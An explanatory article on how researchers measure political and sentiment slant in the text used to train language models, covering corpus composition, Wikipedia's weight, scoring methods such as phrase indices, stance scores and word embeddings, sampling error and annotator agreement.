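# Measuring ideological and sentiment slant in the text used to train language models

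## What are slant, sentiment and stance, and what text do language models learn from?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from a corpus, a very large collection of text that comes mostly from the web. Several studies have found that the models' answers lean to one political side, usually the left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, note that most of this research examines only the answers or methods for changing them. Fewer studies examine the corpus itself. They give each passage in the corpus, or in a sample of it, a label such as "positive" or "left-leaning", then add up the labels to see whether the text leans one way overall. There are several kinds of label, and a result about one kind often does not hold for another.

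### Sentiment, stance, tone and slant

Sentiment is how positive or negative a passage is. "I love this town" is positive and "The trains are a disgrace" is negative. Many passages mention more than one person, and a single label can't show the sentiment toward each. "Alvarez patiently cleaned up the mess that Brandt left behind" is favourable to Alvarez and unfavourable to Brandt, so its overall score might be near zero. Target-oriented sentiment is the sentiment a passage expresses toward one named person or thing. It is usually the more useful measure for political questions, because the average sentiment of a corpus doesn't show who the positive sentiment is directed at.

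Stance is whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral on a stated proposition or policy. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide for political scientists, describes it as how a person would answer a proposition. Stance and sentiment often differ. For example, "Thank heaven the carbon tax is gone" is cheerful but opposes the carbon tax. They can differ even when the sentiment is about a named target. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) includes a tweet that is clearly negative toward Hillary Clinton but clearly supportive of her. A made-up example is "She is a dreadful campaigner and I will vote for her anyway." The target of a stance may also be missing from the text, as *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) notes, whereas target-oriented sentiment needs a target in the passage.

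A tweet's sentiment only partly predicts its stance. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, had people label more than 4,000 tweets for stance and, separately, for sentiment. The tweets covered five targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. They then predicted stance from the human sentiment labels alone, using whichever rule worked best for each target ("positive means in favour" or "positive means against"). These predictions scored an average of 53.1 out of 100 across the targets, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the most common stance and 58.0 for a simple classifier that learned from word sequences. On abortion, the sentiment labels barely improved on always guessing the most common stance (41.3 against 40.3), and on climate change they did worse.

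Part of the reason is that people often oppose one thing by talking about another. In about 27% of the tweets against a target, the opinion expressed was about someone or something else. Mohammad and colleagues give the example of a tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate, from which a reader can infer the writer's view of Donald Trump. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about war reporting, finding that sentiment captures a text's emotional register but misses its political direction. For example, two channels may describe the same strike from opposite sides with equal anger.

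Tone is the choice of words, as distinct from the facts reported. "The senator was convicted of fraud" is bad news for the senator, so its content is negative, but its tone is neutral. "The crooked senator finally got what was coming to him" reports much the same event in a hostile tone. Whether an annotator (the person or program that assigns the label) marks the first sentence as negative depends on the question asked. Mohammad and colleagues asked what kind of language the speaker was using, so that annotators would not grade the events, and the answer for the fraud sentence is neutral. An annotator asked whether the sentence reflects well on the senator would correctly call it negative. So if a study finds more negative sentences about one party's politicians, the cause may be hostile writing or a larger number of convictions.

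Slant is a systematic tilt toward one political side, measured against a stated standard. It is a property of a body of text, not of a single sentence. A corpus of two million angry articles, half for rent control and half against it, would be full of stance and negative sentiment, but it would have no slant if the standard were an even split. If the standard were public opinion, and two thirds of the public favoured rent control, the same corpus would slant against it.

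A tilt can sit in the wording. "Congress raised the estate tax" and "Congress raised the death tax" report the same event, and neither praises or condemns it, but in the United States the second phrase belongs to the tax's opponents. The difference in sentiment is slight. (A crude tool that counts gloomy words might mark down the second sentence because of "death", which would be the right alarm for the wrong reason.)

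The choice of subjects and facts can also slant a text. One article on a mayor might mention the bridge she built under budget, while another mentions the two lawsuits against her office. Every sentence in both may be true and neutral in tone. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) distinguish two parts of Wikipedia's neutrality rule, one about tone and the other about how much weight each view gets. They consider the second just as important and often much harder to assess. Omissions are harder to detect than loaded words because finding them requires comparing the article with an outside list of what it could have covered.

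Even the category "neutral" is hard to define. Ceron and colleagues give the example of a text that describes a country's tax system. The text is informational, but a slight shift in emphasis toward the system's inefficiencies would make it political. They doubt that even human experts can draw this line consistently.

### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model is given a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The procedure does not mark any passage as true or fair. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI with fully public training data. Its pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage, called midtraining, continued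 the same task on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and a last stage added long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice answering requests.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on example conversations that pair requests with good answers, and the task is still to predict the next token. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers to the same request. Olmo 3 adds a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, largely on tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the result. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, so pretraining text outweighs it by about 130 to one. That ratio is a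 poor guide to influence, because post-training comes last and works directly on how the model answers. A tilt in those 45 billion tokens could therefore have a disproportionately large effect.

### Where the text comes from

Most pretraining text starts with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the public web. The raw copy is mostly unusable. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, very short pages and anything not in English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, including politics, and another scored their quality. To decide how much of each topic to keep, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to find the mixture predicted to do best on tests. The chosen mixture contained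 much more science and software than the web does.

None of these steps is designed to filter by politics, but any of them could change the slant of the text that remains. For example, if the quality score favours the prose style of one kind of outlet, the remaining text will also contain a larger share of that kind of outlet's views. The slant of a training corpus may therefore differ from the slant of the web.

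Filtered web collections differ mainly in how they do this cleaning. Google researchers built an early one, C4, in 2019 from a single month of Common Crawl. RefinedWeb supplied the pretraining text for the model Falcon2-11B. Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, is 76.1% Common Crawl, and academic PDFs (13.6%) and computer code (6.9%) make up most of the rest. Web pages make up a smaller share of other collections. *The Pile* (2021) describes an 825 GiB mixture of 22 sources in which pages from Common Crawl account for only 18% of the weight. The chip company Nvidia's recent models fall in between. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered web pages and synthetic text that other models generated from web pages together account for about 49% of the first phase of pretraining and 38% of the second.

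Reference works, above all Wikipedia, are a tiny part of every such mixture.

### Why Wikipedia can count for more than its size

One reason is that developers often train a model several times on a source they trust and only once on the rest of the corpus. English Wikipedia is 0.8% of the raw text in The Pile, and three passes over it double that share. The best-documented recent case is Soofi S, a German-English model from a publicly funded German consortium. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's first training phase uses 10 billion tokens of English Wikipedia five times. Not all developers repeat Wikipedia this way. Olmo 3's first stage used only about two thirds of the Wikipedia text available.

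| Training mixture | Wikipedia text available | Passes | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 6.38 GiB | 3 | 1.53% |
| Soofi S, first phase (English Wikipedia) | 10 billion tokens | 5 | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3, first stage (with Wikibooks) | 3.69 billion tokens | about 0.7 | 0.04% |

These numbers are small, and they leave out text that developers derive from Wikipedia. The same phase of Soofi S includes a synthetic English collection with more than twice the weight of English Wikipedia, about 0.5% of the mixture. Its developers generated it from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles. Olmo 3 uses little Wikipedia text in its first stage, but 3% of its midtraining text is synthetic questions and answers made from Wikipedia. Such text may not keep the tone of the source article, but it presumably keeps the subject and most of the facts, so it would pass on a slant in coverage more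 readily than a slant in wording.

Wikipedia text also reaches training data through copies on other websites. *Wikipedia Text Reuse* (Alshomary, Völske and colleagues, 2018) compared all of English Wikipedia with a tenth of Common Crawl and found 1.6 million cases of reuse on 4,898 websites. The word "Wikipedia" did not appear on 94% of the pages that reused its text, so a developer who removed Wikipedia by name would miss them. The reused text nearly always made up more than 90% of the page's main content. The true number of cases is probably higher, because the search step found only about two thirds of the matches in a test set.

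Those 4,898 sites are only about one in 290 of the sites in the sample, and modern cleaning removes most direct copies. The Olmo 3 team, for example, kept one page from each cluster of near-identical pages. But the team cleaned the web pages and Wikipedia separately, so a copy of a Wikipedia article on another site may well have survived alongside the original. A loose paraphrase is even more likely to have survived.

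Some developers also treat Wikipedia as high-quality text, which affects when a model trains on it as well as how often. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a schedule that gives better sources more weight and shifts toward high-quality text in the later phase of pretraining. Wikipedia is its only named example of such text. By contrast, the examples of good text used to train Olmo 3's quality classifier were answered questions and chatbot conversations, and included no Wikipedia articles.

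### What outsiders can inspect

All these figures come from developers who chose to publish them. Droste and colleagues observe that most developers of supposedly open models release the finished model but disclose little about its training data beyond a total token count. Developers of the leading commercial systems do not release even the model. Licensing explains some of the secrecy. Soofi S was trained partly on a commercial archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications, and the license lets its makers publish statistics about the archive but not its text. Developers may also worry that competitors would copy a good mixture, or that a public list of sources would help copyright holders sue.

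Measurements of slant in training text therefore concentrate on a few open corpora, some of which overlap. Olmo 3 and another open model, SmolLM3, share seven datasets. Ceron and colleagues chose Dolma 3, RefinedWeb and The Pile for their study because the models trained on them share no data. Researchers have to assume that the text behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini resembles the open corpora. This is plausible because the public web is the obvious place for every developer to start, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

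## How is slant in a large body of text turned into a number?

Every method for measuring slant reduces a body of text to one number or a few. Some methods count kind and unkind remarks about politicians, while others count arguments for and against a policy, party catchphrases, or the websites the text came from. The methods can give conflicting results for the same text, as even a very small corpus can show.

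Suppose the ten sentences below are the whole corpus. They are about an invented bill to repeal the federal tax on large inheritances. Alvarez is a Democrat who opposes the bill, and Brandt is the Republican who wrote it.

| Sentence | Sentiment toward the person named | Stance on repeal | Party phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alvarez ran the hearing with patience and good humour. | +1 | neutral | none |
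| 2. Alvarez gave a beautifully clear account of the estate tax. | +1 | neutral | estate tax |
| 3. Alvarez voted against the bill. | 0 | neutral | none |
| 4. Brandt lost his temper twice. | −1 | neutral | none |
| 5. Brandt misquoted his own bill to end the death tax. | −1 | neutral | death tax |
| 6. Brandt voted for the bill. | 0 | neutral | none |
| 7. The estate tax breaks up family farms and should go. | no one named | supports | estate tax |
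| 8. Congress ought to have scrapped the death tax years ago. | no one named | supports | death tax |
| 9. Repealing the estate tax would be simple justice. | no one named | supports | estate tax |
| 10. The so-called death tax falls on a few rich heirs and should stay. | no one named | opposes | death tax |

### Sentiment toward named people

To measure target-oriented sentiment, researchers start with a list of people whose politics are known. They collect the passages that name each person, label each passage +1, 0 or −1 for its sentiment toward that person, average the labels by person, and compare the two parties. In the invented corpus, Alvarez, the Democrat, averages +0.67 and Brandt averages −0.67, a gap of 1.33 in the Democrat's favour.

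Whether a gap is large depends on how much the scores vary within each party. Cohen's d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. This example has only one politician per party, so d is calculated from the sentence labels. Their standard deviation is 0.58 within each party, so d is 1.33 / 0.58, or 2.3.

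Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, applied the method to English Wikipedia. He took 1,628 terms, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations, from existing lists to avoid cherry-picking. For each term, he randomly sampled up to 200 paragraphs and used the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to label the sentiment toward the term in each. As a check, he added 24 terms with undisputed connotations, such as Nelson Mandela and Joseph Goebbels, and the sentiment toward them was positive or negative as expected.

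Rozado's d compares the averages for each name rather than individual mentions. Averaging 200 labels removes most of the variation between mentions, which makes d larger. If politicians' averages had a standard deviation of 0.1, a party gap of 0.05 would give a medium-sized d of 0.5 but would mean only five extra positive labels per hundred mentions. The raw gap is therefore worth looking at as well as d.

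The method misses any text that names nobody on the list, so in the invented corpus it misses the whole argument about the tax. It also misses some text about people on the list. Rozado searched for each member of Congress under two terms, such as "Bernie Sanders" and "Senator Sanders", so the search skips paragraphs that say only "Sanders" or "he", which are probably most of the paragraphs in a biography. Other matches are wrong, since "President Bush" may be the father or the son. An annotator told to grade only tone might well mark sentences 4 and 5 as neutral, which would halve the gap.

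A simpler method skips the labelling and counts positive and negative words near a name. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) applied it to ethnic groups, rather than parties, in C4. Of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The 7.5-point gap shrank to 4.5 within New York Times articles and vanished within Al Jazeera articles, so the figure for the whole corpus depends on which sites supply the text. Word counts also can't show whom a word describes. If a sentence says that one politician patiently cleaned up another's mess, "patiently" and "mess" both count towards the scores of both politicians.

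### Stance on a policy

Stance scoring takes a policy in place of a person. Annotators label the stance of each document, and if S documents support the policy and O oppose it, the score is

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

The score runs from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in support). Three of the ten sentences support repeal and one opposes it, so the score is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = +0.5. Repeal is a Republican cause, so the corpus leans right on this measure, even though its sentences about the Democrat were favorable.

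Ceron and colleagues compute this score for eight policy issues, including law and order, an expanded welfare state and restrictive migration policy. They instruct the labelling model not to count a merely related topic, and to choose a side only if the text states it or strongly implies it.

The formula ignores neutral documents. Three supporting documents and one opposing document give a score of +0.5 whether the corpus contains ten documents or ten million, though in the larger corpus those four would hardly matter. The score should therefore be reported with S + O, the number of documents that take a side. The formula also gives a document with a passing remark the same weight as a manifesto.

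Researchers also have to decide whether each policy counts as left or right. Ceron and colleagues count support for restrictive migration policy as right-leaning, which would put Denmark's Social Democrats on the right on that issue. Keeping the eight scores separate helps, because their average could be near zero for a corpus that is well to the left on welfare and well to the right on policing.

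### Phrases that separate the parties

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) built an index that needs no annotators. It measures whether a newspaper's vocabulary is closer to that of a Republican or a Democrat in the US Congress. They built it in four steps.

1. They counted every two-word and three-word phrase that each member of Congress used in the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of debates, after removing very common words and reducing the rest to their roots.
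2. They dropped phrases that are very rare or very common in newspapers, then kept the 1,000 that best separate the parties by a chi-squared statistic. This statistic is large when the difference between the parties is too big to put down to chance. A plain ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have picked out phrases that one Republican said once and no Democrat said at all.
3. For each phrase *p* they fitted a straight line that predicts how often a member uses the phrase, as a share of the member's uses of all 1,000, from the member's ideology. Their measure of ideology was George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's state or district. The line has an intercept $a_p$ and a slope $b_p$, and the slope is positive for phrases that members from more Republican places use more.
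4. They counted the same phrases in each newspaper *n* and estimated its position, $\hat{y}_n$, from the fitted lines:

$$\hat{y}_n = \frac{\sum_p b_p\,(\tilde{f}_{pn} - a_p)}{\sum_p b_p^2}$$

Here $\tilde{f}_{pn}$ is phrase *p*'s share of the newspaper's uses of all the phrases. Each phrase contributes the difference between its share and its intercept, weighted by its slope, which measures how strongly the phrase tracks ideology. A phrase with a slope of zero therefore has no effect. The result is an estimate of how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

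Two phrases are enough for the invented corpus. In 2005 Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said them 35 and 195 times. "Death tax" therefore made up 88.8% of the Republican uses of the pair and 15.2% of the Democratic uses. Let Republicans have an ideology of +1 and Democrats −1. The line for "death tax" then has an intercept of 0.520 and a slope of 0.368, and the line for "estate tax" has an intercept of 0.480 and a slope of −0.368. The ten sentences contain each phrase three times, so both shares are 0.5:

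$$\hat{y} = \frac{0.368\,(0.500 - 0.520) - 0.368\,(0.500 - 0.480)}{0.368^2 + 0.368^2} \approx -0.05$$

This is almost exactly midway between the parties. The same ten sentences lean left by sentiment, right by stance and neither way by vocabulary, and all three calculations are correct. A researcher studying how a corpus treats politicians should use the first number, and one studying the positions its text supports should use the second. In so small a text, one word can change the third number substantially. Changing a single "estate tax" to "death tax" would move it to +0.40.

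The index is noisy even with 1,000 phrases and whole newspapers. When Gentzkow and Shapiro used it to score members of Congress, the scores correlated at 0.61 with the members' ideology. Squaring that gives 0.37, so they infer that about 63% of the variation among newspapers is likely to be noise. Across newspapers, the index correlated at 0.40 with readers' ratings.

A more serious weakness is that many of the phrases indicate a topic rather than a political position. The most Republican phrases of 2005 include "stem cell", "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry", and the most Democratic include "credit card" and "Rosa Parks". An even-handed article on Rosa Parks would therefore push the index to the left. In an extreme case, the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the mean, largely because it often used the phrase "African American", and Gentzkow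 and Shapiro excluded it. The problem is worse for an encyclopedia or a web corpus than for daily newspapers, which mostly cover the same events.

An article without party phrases is also hard to interpret, because it may be neutral or the method may simply have nothing to measure. Shane Greenstein, who with Feng Zhu was the first to apply the index to Wikipedia, raises this problem in Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012) and reports that follow-up studies favour the first explanation. That may hold on average, but a sentence such as "Brandt lost his temper twice" can be unflattering without containing a party phrase.

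Later versions of the index use different arithmetic and updated phrases. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) adds up the weights of the partisan two-word phrases in each article, classifies the article as right-wing or not, and defines a newspaper's slant as the share of its articles that are right-wing. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, chose 1,000 two-word phrases for each party. He then used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical, to measure how far a text's use of those phrases differs from each party's. When he tested the approach on a million articles from 48 news outlets, the use of party phrases had a correlation of 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias, which is strong evidence that party phrases can rank news outlets.

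A score of zero may not mean that a text is neutral. Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with a standard of unbiased reporting. Rozado adds that Democratic phrases such as "domestic violence" and "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". If so, text with no political content, such as recipes and holiday blogs, could score as slightly Democratic.

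### Labels for whole documents

A more direct approach is to label each document left, neutral or right and report the ratio of left to right. Ceron and colleagues do this with two language models. If one model labels a document left or right and the other labels it neutral, they use the left or right label. If the models pick opposite sides, they use the label from one designated model. Their prompt tells the models to look for partisan vocabulary, agreement with party positions, and one-sided coverage.

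Because the prompt covers all three, this method can in principle detect slant that the narrower measures miss, including some slant by omission. But this also makes it hard to tell what led to a label. The prompt gives "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning vocabulary, although that is also the tax's ordinary legal name. Gentzkow and Shapiro's index uses the phrase only to help rank texts against each other, whereas this method treats it as evidence of slant in its own right. A dry guide to inheritance law could therefore be labeled left-leaning, although the prompt does specify that the bias should be clear.

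The ratio doesn't show how many slanted documents a corpus contains, since four left-leaning documents and two right-leaning ones give the same ratio as four million and two million. It also gives a short blog post and a long report equal weight, even though a model trains on every token of both.

Unequal error rates also distort the ratio. On a test set of news articles, the classifier correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Its published error rates imply that its labels would give a ratio of about 1.4 for that set, compared with 1.8 from the human labels.

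### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes a passage, called the premise, and a short statement, called the hypothesis, and outputs the probability that the statement is true given the passage. The researcher writes the hypothesis, such as "The author of this text supports conservatives," and only has to write a new one to measure something else. In *Political DEBATE*, Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of this kind on 201,691 political documents paired with 852 hypotheses. The smaller of their two models can run on a laptop. Anyone can archive a fixed version, so other researchers can repeat a measurement exactly, which is often impossible with commercial chatbots because their makers replace them.

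*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) uses one of these classifiers to compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model from the AI company xAI. For every sentence of a biography, the classifier gives a probability for each of two hypotheses, that the author supports conservatives and that the author supports liberals. The biography's lean is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second.

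The classifier's output can change sharply with wording. In one pair of sentences, Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a bill banning most abortions. The classifier gave Wikipedia's sentence a probability of 0.000005 for conservative support, and gave 0.9999996 to Grokipedia's, which opens by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

The added words may be true of DeWine, though. The method's main weakness is that the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone else's position, as Koch and Posztos acknowledge. A neutral biography of a very conservative senator will look conservative because it reports conservative votes. Comparing two articles about the same person removes part of this problem, since the person's record is the same in both, but one article may still say more about that record than the other.

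Burnham and colleagues describe two further limits. A hypothesis has to be short and simple, so it can't include a definition with several conditions. Passages with two speakers are also difficult. On posts that quote and answer someone else's post, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best language models at the time, scored only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own models scored 0.62 and 0.88 after training on such posts. News and encyclopedia articles often quote people, but not in the format of a social media post, so that training may not carry over to them.

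### Word embeddings

An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, which an algorithm learns from the words that appear near that word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A researcher can measure slant without labeling any passages by training embeddings on the corpus and checking whether one party's names are closer to pleasant words than the other party's are.

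The standard version is the Word Embedding Association Test, adapted from a psychological test of how quickly people associate two concepts. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, it uses two lists of targets, here left-wing and right-wing names, and two lists of attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. A name's score is its average similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, much like Cohen's d. Rozado used a simpler comparison as a second check on Wikipedia. He trained embeddings on all its articles, treating each full name as a single word, and compared the names with 878 positive and 878 negative words.

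The effect size can be badly misleading when the lists are short. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) points out that it can reach its maximum however small the similarities are. With one name on each side, the standard deviation of the two scores is half the difference between them, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. Scores of 0.011 and 0.010 would give the same effect size as scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

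Word frequency causes larger errors in bias measurements based on word embeddings. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) found that three common embedding methods place frequent words closer to one another than to rarer ones. The pattern persisted after they shuffled the words of the corpus at random, which destroys all meaning, so it comes from the algorithms, not the text. In a controlled experiment, changing only the word frequencies reversed the direction of some measured biases.

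Positive words also tend to be frequent. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) concludes that this alone produced the anti-Black bias that the test had detected in regional text. In politics, a party whose members are mentioned less often could similarly look disliked when it is only obscure. Rozado does not mention matching names by frequency when he describes his method, but he used a different variant from the three that Valentini and colleagues tested, so the size of the distortion in his results is uncertain.

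### Ratings of outlets

Researchers can also score text by its source. Many web corpora record the address of each page, so they can match the addresses to a list of news outlets with known leanings and compare the totals for each leaning. Ratings of an outlet's leaning can be based on its content, its links to politicians, or the audience it shares with other outlets. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) describes one method that places outlets near each other if they share many Twitter followers.

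This is quick and works on billions of pages, but most of the web has no rating. When Ceron and colleagues used it to check their document labels, only about 1.6% of the documents in RefinedWeb came from an outlet on their list. They couldn't run it on The Pile, which doesn't record web addresses. They call the check classifier-free, but they ran it only on documents the classifier had already labelled left or right.

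The make-up of the list also affects the result. Of the 94 popular US outlets on it, 74 (79%) lean left by the paper's definition, which is that more of an outlet's articles lean left than right. A corpus that took the same number of pages from every outlet would therefore appear to lean heavily left. In the three corpora that could be checked, between 80% and 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets, not much more than 79%.

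An outlet's rating is also an average over everything it publishes. An outlet's slant can differ from one issue to another, according to the survey of news media, so a newspaper might be conservative on taxes and liberal on immigration. Its articles on both subjects would get the same rating, as would nonpolitical articles such as football results.

### Samples and confidence intervals

Researchers label a random sample of a training corpus because these methods, except perhaps counting phrases and matching addresses, are too slow to label all of it. Ceron and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one high-end processor to classify 100,000 documents. At that rate, classifying the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates would take more than 250 years.

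Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection in a single pass through the data. To draw *N* documents, the program first keeps the first *N* it reads. It then keeps each later document, the *i*-th, with probability *N*/*i*, and each time it keeps one, it discards a random one of those it already holds. With *N* = 1 and three documents, for example, the first document has a 1/2 chance of being kept when the second is read and then a 2/3 chance when the third is read. Its overall chance is therefore 1/3, the same as for the other two.

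They drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, leaving out the parts devoted to code and mathematics. After they removed text in other languages, 473,837 remained, of which the classifier labelled 18,196 left and 10,260 right. The ratio is 1.77. Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure, and a 95% confidence interval shows by how much. They found it by bootstrapping: a program draws a new sample of the same size from the documents in hand, allowing repeats, recomputes the ratio, and does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.73 to 1.82. With L left-leaning and R right-leaning documents, a standard approximation gives the same interval:

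$$\frac{L}{R} \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{R}}\right)$$

The width of the interval depends on the number of political documents, especially the smaller of the left-leaning and right-leaning counts, not on the size of the corpus. A sample one hundredth as large, with 182 left-leaning and 103 right-leaning documents, would give an interval of about 1.39 to 2.25.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. The calculation treats every label as correct, but labelling errors can be much larger than sampling errors. The unequal labelling errors on the news articles moved the ratio by about 0.4, roughly ten times the margin of error for Dolma 3. The calculation also treats documents as independent, but articles from the same newspaper are not. Ceron and colleagues therefore resampled whole web domains for the outlet check, which gives wider intervals that reflect the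 uncertainty better.

When few documents are political, a random sample contains mostly irrelevant text, so some researchers first select text by keyword. Greenstein and Zhu, for example, began with the Wikipedia articles that contain the word "democrat" or "republican". This can bias the results if one side uses the keywords more than the other. *Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization* (2024) tested this on Twitter. A broad set of keywords came close to the true spread of opinion, but using only the half that the left used more made the debate look much more left-wing, and using only the other half made it look much more right-wing. Searching for "death tax", a term conservatives use for the estate tax, would similarly skew a study of tax policy to the right.

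Rozado sampled by name, aiming for 200 paragraphs per term, so a senator with 300 mentions counts as much as a president with 100,000. This is a sensible way to measure how Wikipedia treats the typical politician. But a model trained on Wikipedia is trained on far more mentions of the president, and an average over all mentions could differ. Averages for less famous names are also less certain because they can rest on fewer labels. If the labels for a name have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error on its average is about ±0.07 with 200 labels and ±0.22 with 20, the minimum for most of Rozado's charts.

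| Method | What it measures | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Target-oriented sentiment | How favourably passages treat named people on each side | Counts bad news as hostility and ignores text that names nobody |
| Stance score | The balance of support and opposition on one policy | Hides how little of the corpus takes a side |
| Left, neutral or right labels | The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents | Shifts if the classifier misses more of one side |
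| Phrase index | Whether the vocabulary is closer to one party's speech in Congress | Mistakes a subject for a side |
| Entailment classifier | The probability that a sentence's author supports a side | Mistakes describing a position for holding it |
| Word embeddings | How close political names are to pleasant and unpleasant words | Mistakes rare names for disliked ones |
| Outlet ratings | The share of text from outlets on each side | Leaves most of the web unrated and treats each outlet as uniform |

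## How much do human annotators disagree, and what does that do to the result?

Most of these methods depend on labels, and even when a language model assigns them, researchers test the model by comparing its labels with people's. But people disagree about political text, sometimes because one of them has misread a passage and sometimes because they have both read it carefully but have different politics. Misreadings and political differences distort a slant score in different ways.

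### How researchers measure agreement

Two annotators who labelled at random would still agree on some documents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of documents on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two annotators label 100 documents as left or right and agree on 80 of them. If each uses the two labels equally often, they would agree on 50 documents by chance alone, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two annotators and use much the same scale.

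Chance agreement rises when one label is very common. If the labels are "neutral" and "political" and both annotators call 90% of documents neutral, they would agree by chance on 82 documents in 100. Agreeing on 80 would give a kappa slightly below zero. Most text in a training corpus has no political content, so high raw agreement is weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

### Agreement on text from a training corpus

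Ceron and colleagues built StancePol, a set of 200 documents from the Dolma training corpus, to test their stance classifier. They sampled from documents whose embeddings were close to those of statements about their eight policy issues. Two people then marked every document as supporting, opposing or neutral on every issue. One was a master's student in data science and business analytics, who needed 22 hours. The other was one of the paper's authors, who has long researched political leaning.

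| Policy issue | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.89 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 0.80 |
| Liberal economic policy | 0.70 |
| Law and order | 0.66 |
| Expanded social welfare | 0.62 |
| Liberal society | 0.55 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.54 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 0.48 |

Average agreement between annotators is about 0.65, which Ceron and colleagues consider good for a subjective task. Agreement varies widely between issues, perhaps because a call for lower emissions is easy to recognise, whereas "restrictive financial policy" covers budget cuts, debt reduction and spending restraint, and a text can favour one of these without favouring the others.

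Even a respectable kappa can leave a lot of doubt about a stance score. Depending on the issue, between 132 and 174 of the 200 final labels were neutral. For the issue with 174, two annotators who used the labels in those proportions would agree by chance about 77% of the time, so a kappa of 0.48 would mean that they agreed on about 176 documents and disagreed on about 24. Only 26 documents were finally labeled as taking a side. The stance score counts only documents that take a side, and in every disagreement at least one annotator thought the document did. The disagreements are therefore concentrated in the few documents that determine the score.

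### Why slanted wording is hard to spot in Wikipedia

Agreement can be lower still when the writers were trying to be neutral. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, collected 230 sentences in which a Wikipedia editor had changed a single word to remove bias. They showed each original sentence to ten workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked for the biased word. Individual workers picked the changed word 30% of the time. It was the most popular answer in 37% of the sentences and among the three most popular in 59%. Random guessing succeeded 2% of the time.

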